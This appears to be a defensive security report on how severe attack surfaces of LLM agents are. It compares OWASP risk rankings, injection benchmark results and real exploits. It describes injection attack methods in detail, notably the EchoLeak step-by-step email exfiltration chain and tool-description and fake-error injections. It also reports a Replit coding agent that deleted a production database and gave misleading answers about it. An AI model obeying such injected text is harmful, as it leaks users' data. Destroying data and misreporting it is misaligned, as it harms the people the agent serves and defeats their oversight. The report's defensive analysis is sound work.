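A severity score depends on the scenario an analyst chooses. OWASP has used another method several times since late 2025, combining the answers of many specialists, but the results are hard to reconcile. In December 2025 it put agent goal hijacking first among ten risks of agents. Its AIVSS document listed goal manipulation last of ten in March 2026, and in August 2026 OWASP put prompt injection first among ten risks of language model applications.

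### A vote checked against incidents

The August list is the latest edition of OWASP's Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications. *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026) credits hundreds of security experts with developing it.

Earlier editions were based entirely on practitioners' votes, but this time OWASP also counted incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records into categories. They sorted 6,639 records, or 86%, and the rest had too little detail.

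The final ranking gave the vote 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgment of people who do this work. They considered 25% enough to move a risk up or down where votes and incidents differed sharply.

OWASP also sorts the ten risks into three concentric rings, which DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes. The outer ring holds entry points for an attack, the middle ring holds weaknesses that make the attack worse, and the center holds the final damage.

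| Rank in 2026 | Rank in 2025 | Risk | What goes wrong | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | Way in |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private data | Damage |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | Amplifier |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The company installs an unsafe component | Way in |
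| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker tampers with training data or the model | Way in |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use up money or computing power | Damage |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | People or software act on a false answer | Damage |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users learn instructions or tool details meant to stay hidden | Amplifier |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in a document index leak text or admit hostile text | Amplifier |
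| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | Amplifier |

One attack can involve all three of the top-ranked risks. Suppose a hostile email injects an instruction into an assistant (ranked first). The assistant has a permission to forward mail that it never needed (third), and it uses this to send private messages to the attacker (second). It makes little sense to ask which of the three is most severe, because each describes a different part of the same event, and the company suffers one loss.

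### Why prompt injection stayed first

On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten at all, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported. It stayed first because practitioners voted it first, but the published weights don't fully explain the result. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the two sets of ranks. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incident record:

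0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive information disclosure ranked similarly in the votes and the incident data. If it came second in both, its average rank of 2 would have put it first, so OWASP must have combined the two in another way. It may have averaged scores instead of ranks, which would give a big lead in the vote more weight, or adjusted the result by judgment.

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". It argues that companies work so hard to block injection that few successful attacks reach a public database, so the count understates the danger. This is plausible, but the count could be low for other reasons. Some companies reject injection reports as duplicates, as Thacker complained, which would keep some flaws out of the databases. A classifier might also file an attack under its result, so that an injected email that leaks data counts as disclosure. Or attackers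 may rarely try injection. The count doesn't show which of these explanations apply, and none of them indicates how much damage a successful injection could do.

Misinformation had the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record, and it rose two places. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls this the widest gap in the list. Its example is a code-checking assistant that invents a serious flaw and files an urgent report, so an engineer spends three hours looking for it. An error like this could happen every week and still cost less in a year than one stolen customer database. Invicti adds that wrong answers become more dangerous when an agent can change live systems. That is true, but the agent's permissions then account for most of the damage.

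A high rank from incident counts therefore shows that something happens often, or at least that people often record it. This is better evidence of likelihood than of severity. It is limited even for likelihood, because an entry in a vulnerability database shows that somebody found a flaw, which attackers may never have used.

A category's rank can also hide large differences in severity within it. Hidden context exposure ranks eighth, but Invicti reports that OWASP's severity levels for it range from informational to critical. A user who learns the assistant's standing instructions may gain nothing. In critical cases, the leaked information helps an attacker run code or steal data on a large scale.

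Excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third, has the strongest support of the three risks that moved up, and the incident record supports the vote. In the announcement by OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk where expert judgment and the record agree most clearly. OWASP traces it to unnecessary functions, permissions and freedom to act alone. These three causes also determine how far a successful attacker can get, so of the ten entries this one comes closest to measuring severity.

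Unbounded consumption rose even further, from tenth to sixth, mainly because practitioners now worry more about cost. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including calls to outside services and new cloud jobs. The bill can be large. A company can limit it in advance with a spending cap, but no similar cap exists for a secret that has already leaked.

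Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, although OWASP widened the entry to include programs that automatically load links in a model's output, one way stolen data leaves an agent. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says the risk dropped in the ranking because those above it became more urgent, not because it became safer. A drop on such a list is therefore not evidence that an attack does less damage than it did a year earlier.

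### The list for agents

OWASP intends the August list for models that serve as a component inside an application. The project leads refer readers to a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, for models that can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) announced this list on December 10, 2025.

More than 100 researchers, practitioners, companies and technology providers contributed, according to the announcement. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes thousands of comments and a review board with members from the US standards agency NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Cisco and other organizations. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk given in January, lists banks, an aircraft maker and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre among the participants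 in the consultation, and describes the method as combining real incidents with expert views. None of these accounts gives a voting formula like the one for the August list, so readers can't tell how the project turned the contributors' opinions into a ranking.

| Position | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | Attackers use text to change what the agent is trying to do |
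| 2 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent picks up or passes on more authority than the task needs |
| 4 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Poisoned or fake tools, prompts or agents join the system as it runs |
| 5 | Unexpected code execution | Crafted text leads the agent to write or run harmful code |
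| 6 | Memory and context poisoning | Attackers plant false information that affects later work |
| 7 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Attackers forge, alter or resend messages between agents |
| 8 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents |
| 9 | Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because the agent sounds convincing |
| 10 | Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose |

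Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks are not theoretical, and they name a real case or a published attack for six of the ten. They name none for the other four, which are identity and privilege abuse, inter-agent communication, cascading failures and trust exploitation. Three of these are in the bottom half of the list. That may be because the contributors gave weight to known cases, or only because few companies had yet connected many agents together.

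The example they give for rogue agents involved no attacker. According to Sotiropoulos, a coding agent from Replit invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. Companies have good reason to worry about such accidents, which show what damage an agent's permissions can allow when something goes wrong. But an accident has no point of entry, so the tenth position doesn't indicate which attack surface to protect.

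### AIVSS and its own survey

AIVSS covers its own ten risks, which OWASP says are listed in descending order of "expert-assessed severity". An appendix to the same document reports a December 2025 survey in which contributors judged the relative severity of the ten risks, and the resulting order differs considerably from the main list. The table below follows the main list. Its last column shows the closest entries in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, based on OWASP's own mapping.

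| Position in AIVSS | Risk | Result in the survey | Closest entries in the agentic Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool misuse | Upper middle | Tool misuse (2), unexpected code execution (5) |
| 2 | Access control violation | Highest | Identity and privilege abuse (3), rogue agents (10) |
| 3 | Cascading failures | Lower | Cascading failures (8) |
| 4 | Orchestration exploitation | Upper middle | Inter-agent communication (7) |
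| 5 | Identity impersonation | Middle | Trust exploitation (9) |
| 6 | Memory manipulation | Upper middle | Memory and context poisoning (6) |
| 7 | Critical systems interaction | Just below the highest | None |
| 8 | Supply chain | Middle | Supply chain (4) |
| 9 | Untraceability | Lower | None |
| 10 | Goal manipulation | Just below the highest | Agent goal hijack (1) |

Goal manipulation is last in the main list, near the top in the survey and first in the agentic Top 10. Cascading failures are third in the main list but toward the lower end of the survey. Critical systems interaction, meaning an agent's connection to systems such as power grids or payment systems, came close to the top of the survey, but in the agentic Top 10 OWASP treats it only as a secondary aspect of goal hijack, tool misuse and code execution.

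Some of the same people worked on these rankings, which makes the disagreement more surprising. OWASP states that the agentic Top 10 is largely based on the AIVSS categories. Bargury co-leads AIVSS and sat on the review board for the agentic list. The survey came out in the same month as that list.

OWASP doesn't explain the conflict, but the two ratings probably differ because they apply to different kinds of agent. By OWASP's account, survey respondents rated goal manipulation highly because it can lead to irreversible effects when an agent works with production systems, money or safety controls. OWASP's scored scenario for the same risk involves a much weaker assistant, so both ratings can be right.

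The survey is weak evidence for any exact order. OWASP calls it an "external validation signal", but the respondents were contributors to the project, so they were not really outsiders. OWASP doesn't state in its written account how many people answered. The average scores of the ten risks covered only 31% of the possible range, which OWASP takes as support for its view that the risks are closely connected.

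The meaning of the 31% spread depends on how the respondents scored the risks. If each of them ranked the ten risks from 1 to 10, the highest and lowest averages were fewer than three places apart, which happens only when people disagree a great deal. Full agreement would have produced averages running from 1 to 10. If they instead rated each risk separately, for example from 1 to 5, the same spread could mean they agreed that all ten were about equally serious. Either way, a company would have little reason to protect against the risk in fourth place before the one in fifth.

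The top result is somewhat firmer. OWASP reports that respondents consistently ranked access control violation highest, because authorization failures give an attacker the most direct path to unauthorized actions. The closest entry in the agentic Top 10 ranks third, as does excessive agency in the August list, so experts asked in three different ways all put excess authority near the top.

### Why the lists disagree

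OWASP says that its agentic Top 10 emphasizes attackers' techniques and the ways agents fail, while AIVSS describes weaknesses of the whole system that an analyst can score. Rogue agents, for example, have their own entry in the Top 10, but AIVSS treats them as the result of failures in access control, record keeping and the protection of goals.

The damage from one attack can therefore count toward several categories, depending on which part of the attack an expert considers. Sotiropoulos gives an example for trust exploitation, the ninth agentic risk. A poisoned memory entry influences the policy checks on a fraudulent supplier payment. The assistant reports that the payment passed, and a finance worker approves it. An expert who considers where the attack began would file the loss under memory poisoning, the sixth risk, while one who considers the final mistake would file it under trust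 exploitation. If the poisoned entry came from an email that the assistant had summarized, the loss could equally belong under goal hijack, the first risk.

Prompt injection causes most of this overlap. In a June 2026 report, OWASP mapped it to six of the ten agentic categories, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. This is unsurprising because, as defined, goal hijack, tool misuse and unexpected code execution can all begin with crafted text. The mapping fits the view that injection enables other attacks, but it doesn't show that injection causes 60% of attacks or damage, because the categories are not equally common or harmful.

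The experts also answered different questions. Respondents to the AIVSS survey judged severity. Practitioners voting on the August list chose the risks that matter most, which may have led them to consider how often something happens, how hard it is to stop and how much they already spend on it. A risk can top such a vote because it is widespread. This probably raises injection's rank, since an attacker can try it wherever a model reads outside text. An attack on a software publisher takes far more work but might do more damage.

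Rankings also depend on how a list divides its categories. AIVSS has one entry for tool misuse and one for access control, and each corresponds to two entries in the agentic Top 10. Where incidents affect the ranking, splitting a category divides its incidents between the parts, so each part may rank lower than the whole did, and merging categories has the opposite effect. OWASP widened several entries in the August list instead of adding new ones, so a rank from 2025 and a rank from 2026 may not refer to quite the same thing.

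Neither AIVSS nor the two Top 10 lists rank attack surfaces. The entry closest to an attack surface in all three is the supply chain, which is fourth in both Top 10 lists and eighth in AIVSS. The lists are more useful for checking whether an inventory has missed something, such as forged messages between agents or approvals that people give without thinking.

### What specialists advise companies to do first

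Experts and vendors agree much more about the remedy than about the ranking. The leads of the August list advise developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools it. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that prompt injection once seemed as avoidable as SQL injection. He now considers it unavoidable.

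Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, says a company can't guarantee that the model will resist an attack, but it can set exact limits on the model's credentials. These should reach only what the task needs, expire quickly and be easy to revoke. An attacker who fools an agent limited to one customer's record gets only that record, whereas broader access might have exposed the whole database. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Ariel Fogel, speaking at Infosecurity Europe in June, also called for limits on what an agent can do after an injection attack, and for monitoring that works as fast as the agent.

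Some of this advice benefits the people who give it. Four security companies began sponsoring the OWASP project when it announced the August list, and the same announcement introduced a standard for enforcing limits on agents while they run. Companies that sell such controls have reason to welcome a list that recommends them. But removing a permission doesn't require buying anything, and government agencies, which have nothing to sell, support the same approach, as David C's worst-case rule and the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example show.

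Larry Maccherone of Lumenize disagrees with the high rank for excessive agency. In Maccherone's view, a system needs enough freedom to act if it is to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave a company less secure. Maccherone would rather have systems that notice failures quickly and adapt, arguing that nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance because the agent produces it afresh each time it runs.

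Quick detection reduces damage that builds up over time, such as a slow leak or a growing cloud bill, but it does little about a bank transfer that goes through in seconds or a password that an attacker has already copied. A limit on permissions doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do. If an agent can pay out at most $500 a day, an attacker with full control of it can't take more than that, whichever of the ten categories the attack belongs to.

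## What controlled attack experiments show for each surface

Expert rankings can't show how an agent responds when somebody attacks it. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and attacks that they run against several models. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that reach a goal chosen by the tester. In these tests the attacker has already placed text or code where the agent will meet it, so the success rate covers only the second half of an attempted attack:

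chance of compromise = chance of gaining access to the surface × chance of success with that access

Attacks can succeed more often on surfaces that are harder to reach. Zheng and colleagues ran seven agents through 750 tasks in food delivery, shops and travel booking, with 50 tasks for each of their five surfaces in each setting. They counted an attack as successful if the agent broke a safety rule written for that task. Depending on the agent, 25 to 60% of attacks succeeded. Manipulated product information and other content from the environment worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 16% of shop tasks. When the attacker could alter tool results or the agent's standing instructions, success rates rose above 80% for four of the seven agents. Any seller can try manipulating product information, but few outsiders can rewrite an agent's instructions. Ordinary user requests were an exception, because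 they require no special access but succeeded more than 40% of the time against four agents in shops.

### From older benchmarks to newer ones

InjecAgent (2024), AgentDojo (2024) and Agent Security Bench (2025) made such measurements routine. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the sizes of these three benchmarks, none of which uses MCP. InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases with simulated tools, AgentDojo has 629 with tools that really run, and Agent Security Bench has 96,000 with simulated tools.

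Researchers still use AgentDojo as a test environment, but a good score on the older attacks now means little because OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests. Newer benchmarks record more about where each attack enters. *LivePI* (2026) treats WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack as separate surfaces because each delivers messages to the agent differently. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a terminal, keeps separate lists of surfaces for where the attacker plants the text and how the agent reads it. For instance, a sentence planted in a code repository might reach the agent as command output.

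### The same text through two surfaces

Most benchmarks use different attack texts for different surfaces, so a gap in success rates between surfaces could come from the wording. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by putting the same malicious text in either the output or the description of a tool the attacker controlled. They kept the user's task, the attacker's goal, the available tools and the test for success the same. They made 6,830 attempts on 13 models in AgentDojo's four settings (banking, the chat service Slack, travel and office work).

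| Model | Success through tool output | Success through tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Average of all 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% |

On average, tool outputs appear slightly more dangerous than tool descriptions, but for many individual models they are not. GPT-5.4 withstood all 403 attacks through tool output, so a company that tested only that surface would have considered it safe. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model with the better record on outputs had the worse record on descriptions.

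These results also qualify the finding in *MCP-ITP* that injections written for outputs mostly fail when placed in descriptions. That was true of GPT-4.1, but Gemini 3 Flash followed the same text far more often when it was in the description.

The gap between surfaces was smaller for most models. Testing only outputs understated a model's worse result by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The mean was higher, at 9.1 points, mostly because of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. In 40 of 52 cases, a model's results in three settings correctly predicted which surface would be weaker in the fourth, so a company can learn something from earlier tests of the model it uses, even if those tests involved different work.

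Defenses depended on the surface too. Sakib and colleagues tried three of them on three models in the banking setting.

| Defense | Success through output | Success through description | User tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking outside text with delimiters | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
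| Filtering the list of tools | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

The first two defenses left descriptions as exposed as before. The filter stopped every attack by withholding tool specifications from the model, but the agent then failed at most of its work. Because the filter takes tools away, it may reduce the severity of a compromise as well as its likelihood.

In this experiment, the attack surface affected how often attacks succeeded but not what the attacker gained from a success. This is consistent with the earlier argument that all content surfaces in an unrestricted agent have the same worst case. It isn't independent evidence, because the researchers fixed the attacker's goal and the agent's tools in advance.

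### Twelve attacks on MCP tools

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on three stages of tool use: planning, when the model reads tool names and descriptions; invocation, when it fills in a tool's arguments; and response, when it reads the result. They built 405 malicious tools by altering real ones and ran about 2,000 attacks against each of ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1.

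| Attack | Stage | Average success | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a tool description | Planning | 20.2% | 0.0%, 66.9% |
| Request for an unnecessary argument | Invocation | 76.5% | 36.3%, 98.8% |
| Output that pretends to come from the user | Response | 45.7% | 0.3%, 91.8% |
| Output that pretends to be an error message | Response | 39.2% | 1.3%, 85.3% |
| Instruction in a retrieved file | Response | 20.0% | 0.0%, 75.0% |
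| Description and false user message | Several | 56.1% | 22.0%, 95.4% |
| Description and false error | Several | 52.9% | 22.1%, 95.4% |
| Look-alike name and false error | Several | 14.6% | 0.0%, 35.0% |
| Promotional description and false error | Several | 30.4% | 1.3%, 62.5% |
| Promotional description and false user message | Several | 32.4% | 0.0%, 65.0% |
| Promotional description and unnecessary argument | Several | 42.5% | 5.0%, 86.3% |
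| Redirection to a second tool and unnecessary argument | Several | 53.8% | 8.8%, 93.8% |

The ranges are so wide that the averages predict little about any one agent. GPT-5 almost never obeyed a false user message (0.3%), but it followed instructions in tool descriptions 48.9% of the time. GPT-4o mini obeyed false user messages 91.8% of the time and instructions in tool descriptions only 2.6% of the time. The rates for retrieved files are also rough, because they are all multiples of 5%. This suggests that each model was tested only 20 times and that one more successful attack would have raised its rate by five percentage points.

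Combining surfaces often helped the attacker. A false user message succeeded more often when the tool's description also carried a malicious instruction. An attacker who runs an MCP server controls both, so a defender who tests them separately may underestimate what that attacker can do.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are least secure at the invocation stage and that attackers can easily obtain data through tool arguments. The first claim rests on a single attack, which had a 76.5% success rate. In that attack, the malicious tool includes an argument for the name of the language model calling it, and the attack succeeds if the agent fills in the name. The experiment didn't test whether an agent that reveals its model's name would also supply a password, which it might refuse to do.

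They also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. This may be partly because weaker models fail at the attacker's task for the same reasons they fail at the user's. Only 19.7% of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded, but that model completed just 34.1% of the users' tasks while under attack. When the researchers switched on the thinking mode of Qwen3 8B, which lets it reason before answering, the model completed more user tasks (65.0%, up from 51.2%) and more attacks succeeded (57.1%, up from 47.2%). GPT-5 was an exception, completing 84.3% of user tasks with a below-average attack success rate of 37.2%.

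The researchers compare models by multiplying the share of user tasks completed under attack by the share of attacks that fail. GPT-5 scores 0.843 × 0.628, or about 53%, the highest of the ten models. The score helps identify models that seem safe only because they complete few tasks. But it ignores damage, so revealing the model's name lowers an agent's score as much as adding an attacker's login key to a file.

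### When the list of tools is false

The WebMCP experiment by Lee and colleagues produced even larger differences. Across ten attacks, the average success rate ranged from 0% for adding a tool with a neutral name and description to 100% for registering a fake tool before the real one. Hiding an instruction in a 1,203-word description worked in 72% of runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 35% on GPT-5.4 and none on Claude Opus 4.6.

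Early registration worked just as well on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Misleading descriptions were less effective on the newer models, averaging 59% compared with 74% on the older ones.

Timing matters for both kinds of attack. In a separate test, replacing a tool always worked if the attacker did it before the agent started work, and never worked after the agent had read the list of tools. Malicious tool descriptions worked in 82% of runs when the tool appeared before any sensitive data had entered the task, and in 28% when it appeared just before the final action.

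The 87% success rate for the read-only hint comes from a small test in one task, where the malicious tool also had a more businesslike name than the neutral tool used for comparison. In the main experiment, which used a different tool and averaged results over four tasks, the hint worked in only 6% of runs. The hint can clearly help an attacker, but its effect depends heavily on the tool's name and the task.

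The low completion rates may overstate how easily a user would notice a fake tool. Lee and colleagues attribute those rates to the way they wrote the tools, and a real attacker could return normal-looking results and let the task continue. Lee and colleagues also used a software substitute for Chrome's own version of WebMCP, so the rates in an ordinary browser may differ.

In their tests of two defenses, the measured attack success rate depended on how success was defined. One defense rejected a second tool with the same name from a different source, and the other restricted what data third-party tools could receive. Together they reduced successful attacks to 0%, where an attack succeeded if data reached the attacker. The agents still called the malicious tool in most attempts. A tester who counted those calls as successes could therefore report that the defense against misleading descriptions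 had largely failed, although no data leaked.

### Hostile code inside a tool

In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied hostile tool code by having language models write it. Such a tool can generally read the agent's files, but it can access the user's conversation only if the model includes it in the tool's arguments.

The researchers defined 13 harmful behaviors, such as stealing credentials, deleting files and slowing the agent down, and produced 100 tools for each. A checking program ran every tool in a controlled environment with invented data and accepted it only if the behavior occurred. Producing each working tool with closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cost one to four cents. The researchers also hid the behaviors in 5,727 real tools, which they designed to keep working normally.

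The researchers discarded the tools that failed, so the 100% success rate of the accepted tools can't be compared with the success rates for injected text. The experiment also didn't measure whether users would install the tools or agents would select them, and an actual attack needs both.

VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, missed all 1,300 of the purpose-built tools. A combination of six scanners, including three made for agent tools, still missed 332, or 26%. That overall rate counts every missed tool equally, regardless of the damage it can do. The combination missed 8% of the tools that waste processor time but 76% of those that encrypt the user's files, which a company might find far more damaging.

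### Recent models and repeated attempts

Many models in these experiments are now several generations old. More recent figures come from system cards, the reports developers publish about a model's tests. To test for injection, Anthropic uses outside specialists, a public bug bounty that rewards people for finding successful attacks, and adaptive attackers, who change their approach based on what has failed. The adaptive tests cover coding, computer use (operating a graphical interface) and web browsing.

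*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of one of the company's system cards, shows how quickly the rates fell between models released in 2026.

| Model | Computer use, one attempt | Browser without safeguards | Browser with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% | 0.0% |

Each column shows a clear improvement. In computer use, Mythos Preview was about 40 times as resistant as Opus 4.6. Comparisons between columns are less reliable because the rates may count different things. The computer-use rates count single attempts, but the browser rates all match whole numbers out of 148, so they may count test scenarios, each of which could include many attempts. That difference alone may make the browser look more dangerous than computer use.

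Zero successes in 148 tests also don't prove that the true rate is zero. If the tests were independent and representative, a true rate of 2% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time.

Later models continued to do well. In coding, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites the Fable 5 system card. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, had the best result to date on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic also reports in the Opus 5 system card that the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. These models are among the most capable available, so the link between capability and vulnerability in the MCP experiment doesn't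 hold generally.

A low attack success rate can be misleading if attackers can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. On the same benchmark, success rates against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached up to 92%.

| Attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 | Measured success | Success if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
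|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

For the first ten attempts, trying again helped almost as much as it would if each attempt were independent. After that, the attacker's overall chance of success was far lower than independent attempts would give, as in the computer-use results VentureBeat reported.

Readers can thus infer little about a determined attacker's chances from a low success rate per attempt unless the tester also publishes how many scenarios failed at least once. Suppose testers make 200 attempts in every scenario and 0.41% of all attempts succeed, an average of 0.82 successes per scenario. If no scenario had more than one success, the attacker would get through in 82% of them. If all the successes fell in scenarios where every attempt worked, the attacker would get through in only 0.41%. The test for Fable 5 also used 200 attempts per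 scenario, so if its 0.41% is a share of attempts, the share of scenarios in which an attacker got through could be anywhere between these two figures.

The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the surface. Anyone can send a hundred emails to a shared mailbox, although a flood of odd messages may attract attention. Someone who takes over a software publisher's account may get one attempt before the publisher notices. The success rate over repeated attempts is therefore more relevant to the mailbox, and the success rate of a single attempt is more relevant to the publisher's account.

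### Weighting success by damage

Attack success rates, however accurate, don't measure damage. An agent with a low average rate might fail mainly on the most harmful tasks. In a January 2025 post about tests of agent hijacking, the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) recommended reading results task by task as well as on average, because the consequences of a hijacking range from a harmless email to malicious code running on a computer.

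In the experiment with identical text, Sakib and colleagues found that differences between models depended even more on the attacker's goal than on the surface. An average over goals therefore hides variation in both likelihood and damage, which is another reason to look at individual tasks.

Lee and colleagues took a step toward measuring damage when they graded their four tasks by severity, from searching for articles to updating a graphics driver. However, they average the four tasks in their main results, and in each task they count an attack as successful if the agent calls the malicious tool and data reaches the attacker. This definition doesn't capture what might be the most harmful outcome of the driver task, a malicious driver on the machine.

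MCP Security Bench gives the attacker six possible goals and counts them equally. One is to learn the model's name, which is the only goal in attacks that request an unnecessary argument. The other five appear in attacks that use false outputs, and they vary widely in the damage they cause. The points below are invented for illustration.

| Attacker's goal | Damage points |
|---|---|
| Learn the model's name | 1 |
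| Gain remote control of the computer | 100 |
| Obtain personal data | 20 |
| Change sensitive data | 20 |
| Stop a running program | 10 |
| Save a list of the agent's tools | 2 |

If the last five goals have equal numbers of tests and succeed equally often, their average damage is (100 + 20 + 20 + 10 + 2) ÷ 5 = 30.4 points. Multiplying this by the success rate gives the expected damage per attack:

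- unnecessary argument: 0.765 × 1 = 0.8 points
- false user message in a tool's output: 0.457 × 30.4 = 13.9 points

The argument attack has by far the highest success rate, but when the attacks are weighted by damage, the false user message does about 18 times as much harm. This ranking doesn't depend on assuming equal success across the five goals. If the successful attacks had been concentrated on the least harmful goal, the false user message would still score about 3.5 points. The exact points don't matter much either, because the false user message ranks above the argument attack whenever the average damage from the five goals is more than 1.7 times the damage from revealing the model's name.

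An attacker who learns the model's name can choose a better surface for the next attack, because models have such different weaknesses. The points for remote control, on the other hand, may be too high for what the test measured. The agent only had to write a login key into an ordinary text file, which doesn't give anyone access to the computer. In the personal-data test, the agent copied a phone number from one local file to another, so the number never left the machine. Both are reasonable substitutes for dangerous actions, but neither shows that an attacker could have completed the intrusion or the theft.

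The weighted scores measure expected damage, so they depend on success rates. A severity ranking would compare only the worst outcomes, 1 point against 100, but those outcomes reflect the goals the researchers chose rather than the most damage each surface allows. If an agent's prompt contained a password, a malicious tool could request that as an argument instead of the model's name, and the worst outcome for the two surfaces might be the same. The benchmark is therefore evidence only about likelihood.

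A benchmark can make this combination easier by recording the surface and goal of every attack. *LivePI* does so for 169 cases, covering seven surfaces, twelve techniques and five goals. A company could apply its own damage values to these results, since the harm from a leaked file may range from trivial to ruinous depending on the firm. The estimates would be rough, because there are fewer than five cases, on average, for each pairing of a surface with a goal.

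## What published software vulnerabilities show

Flaws found in released products are better evidence than benchmark results of how much damage a compromise could do. In a benchmark, researchers decide what the agent can reach and what the attacker wants, but when they test a released product, they have to work with the permissions it already has. Many of these flaws receive a CVE, a public identifier for a known software vulnerability, usually with a short description and a CVSS severity score.

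### Stealing company data with an email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attack on it that the company Aim Security discovered in January 2025. The attacker only has to send the employee an email, and the attack then runs as follows:

1. The email contains instructions to collect confidential details, worded as an ordinary request to the employee. Microsoft's injection filter doesn't recognize them as instructions to an AI.
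2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal information, and both enter the prompt.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software normally removes outside links, but it misses this one because of an alternative notation.
4. The employee's screen loads the image automatically. A browser rule blocks images from unknown sites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allows. The confidential details reach the attacker's server as part of the address.

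The employee never clicks on anything. The email also tells Copilot not to mention it, so at most the employee sees a broken image.

Copilot could read whatever the employee could, which increased the potential damage. But it couldn't send email on its own, and the attacker received only details that Copilot had already retrieved, not a copy of the mailbox. In May 2025, a month before Aim Security published the flaw, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a live product, not that attackers had used it.

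*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing the data. The attack worked every time in repeated tests. The agent made the request from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have noticed it.

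### Taking over a computer through a login address

The program mcp-remote connects an agent application to MCP servers on the internet. A server that requires a login sends the program the address of a login page. Intruder's *CVE-2025-6514* explains that a hostile server could craft this address so that the user's operating system ran part of it as a command. The software company JFrog found the flaw and disclosed it in July 2025.

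This is a conventional coding mistake, much like SQL injection, and it works even if the model never reads the attacker's text. The attack happens during login, before the agent calls any tool, so reviewing each tool call would not stop it. The command runs with the permissions of mcp-remote, which are normally the user's.

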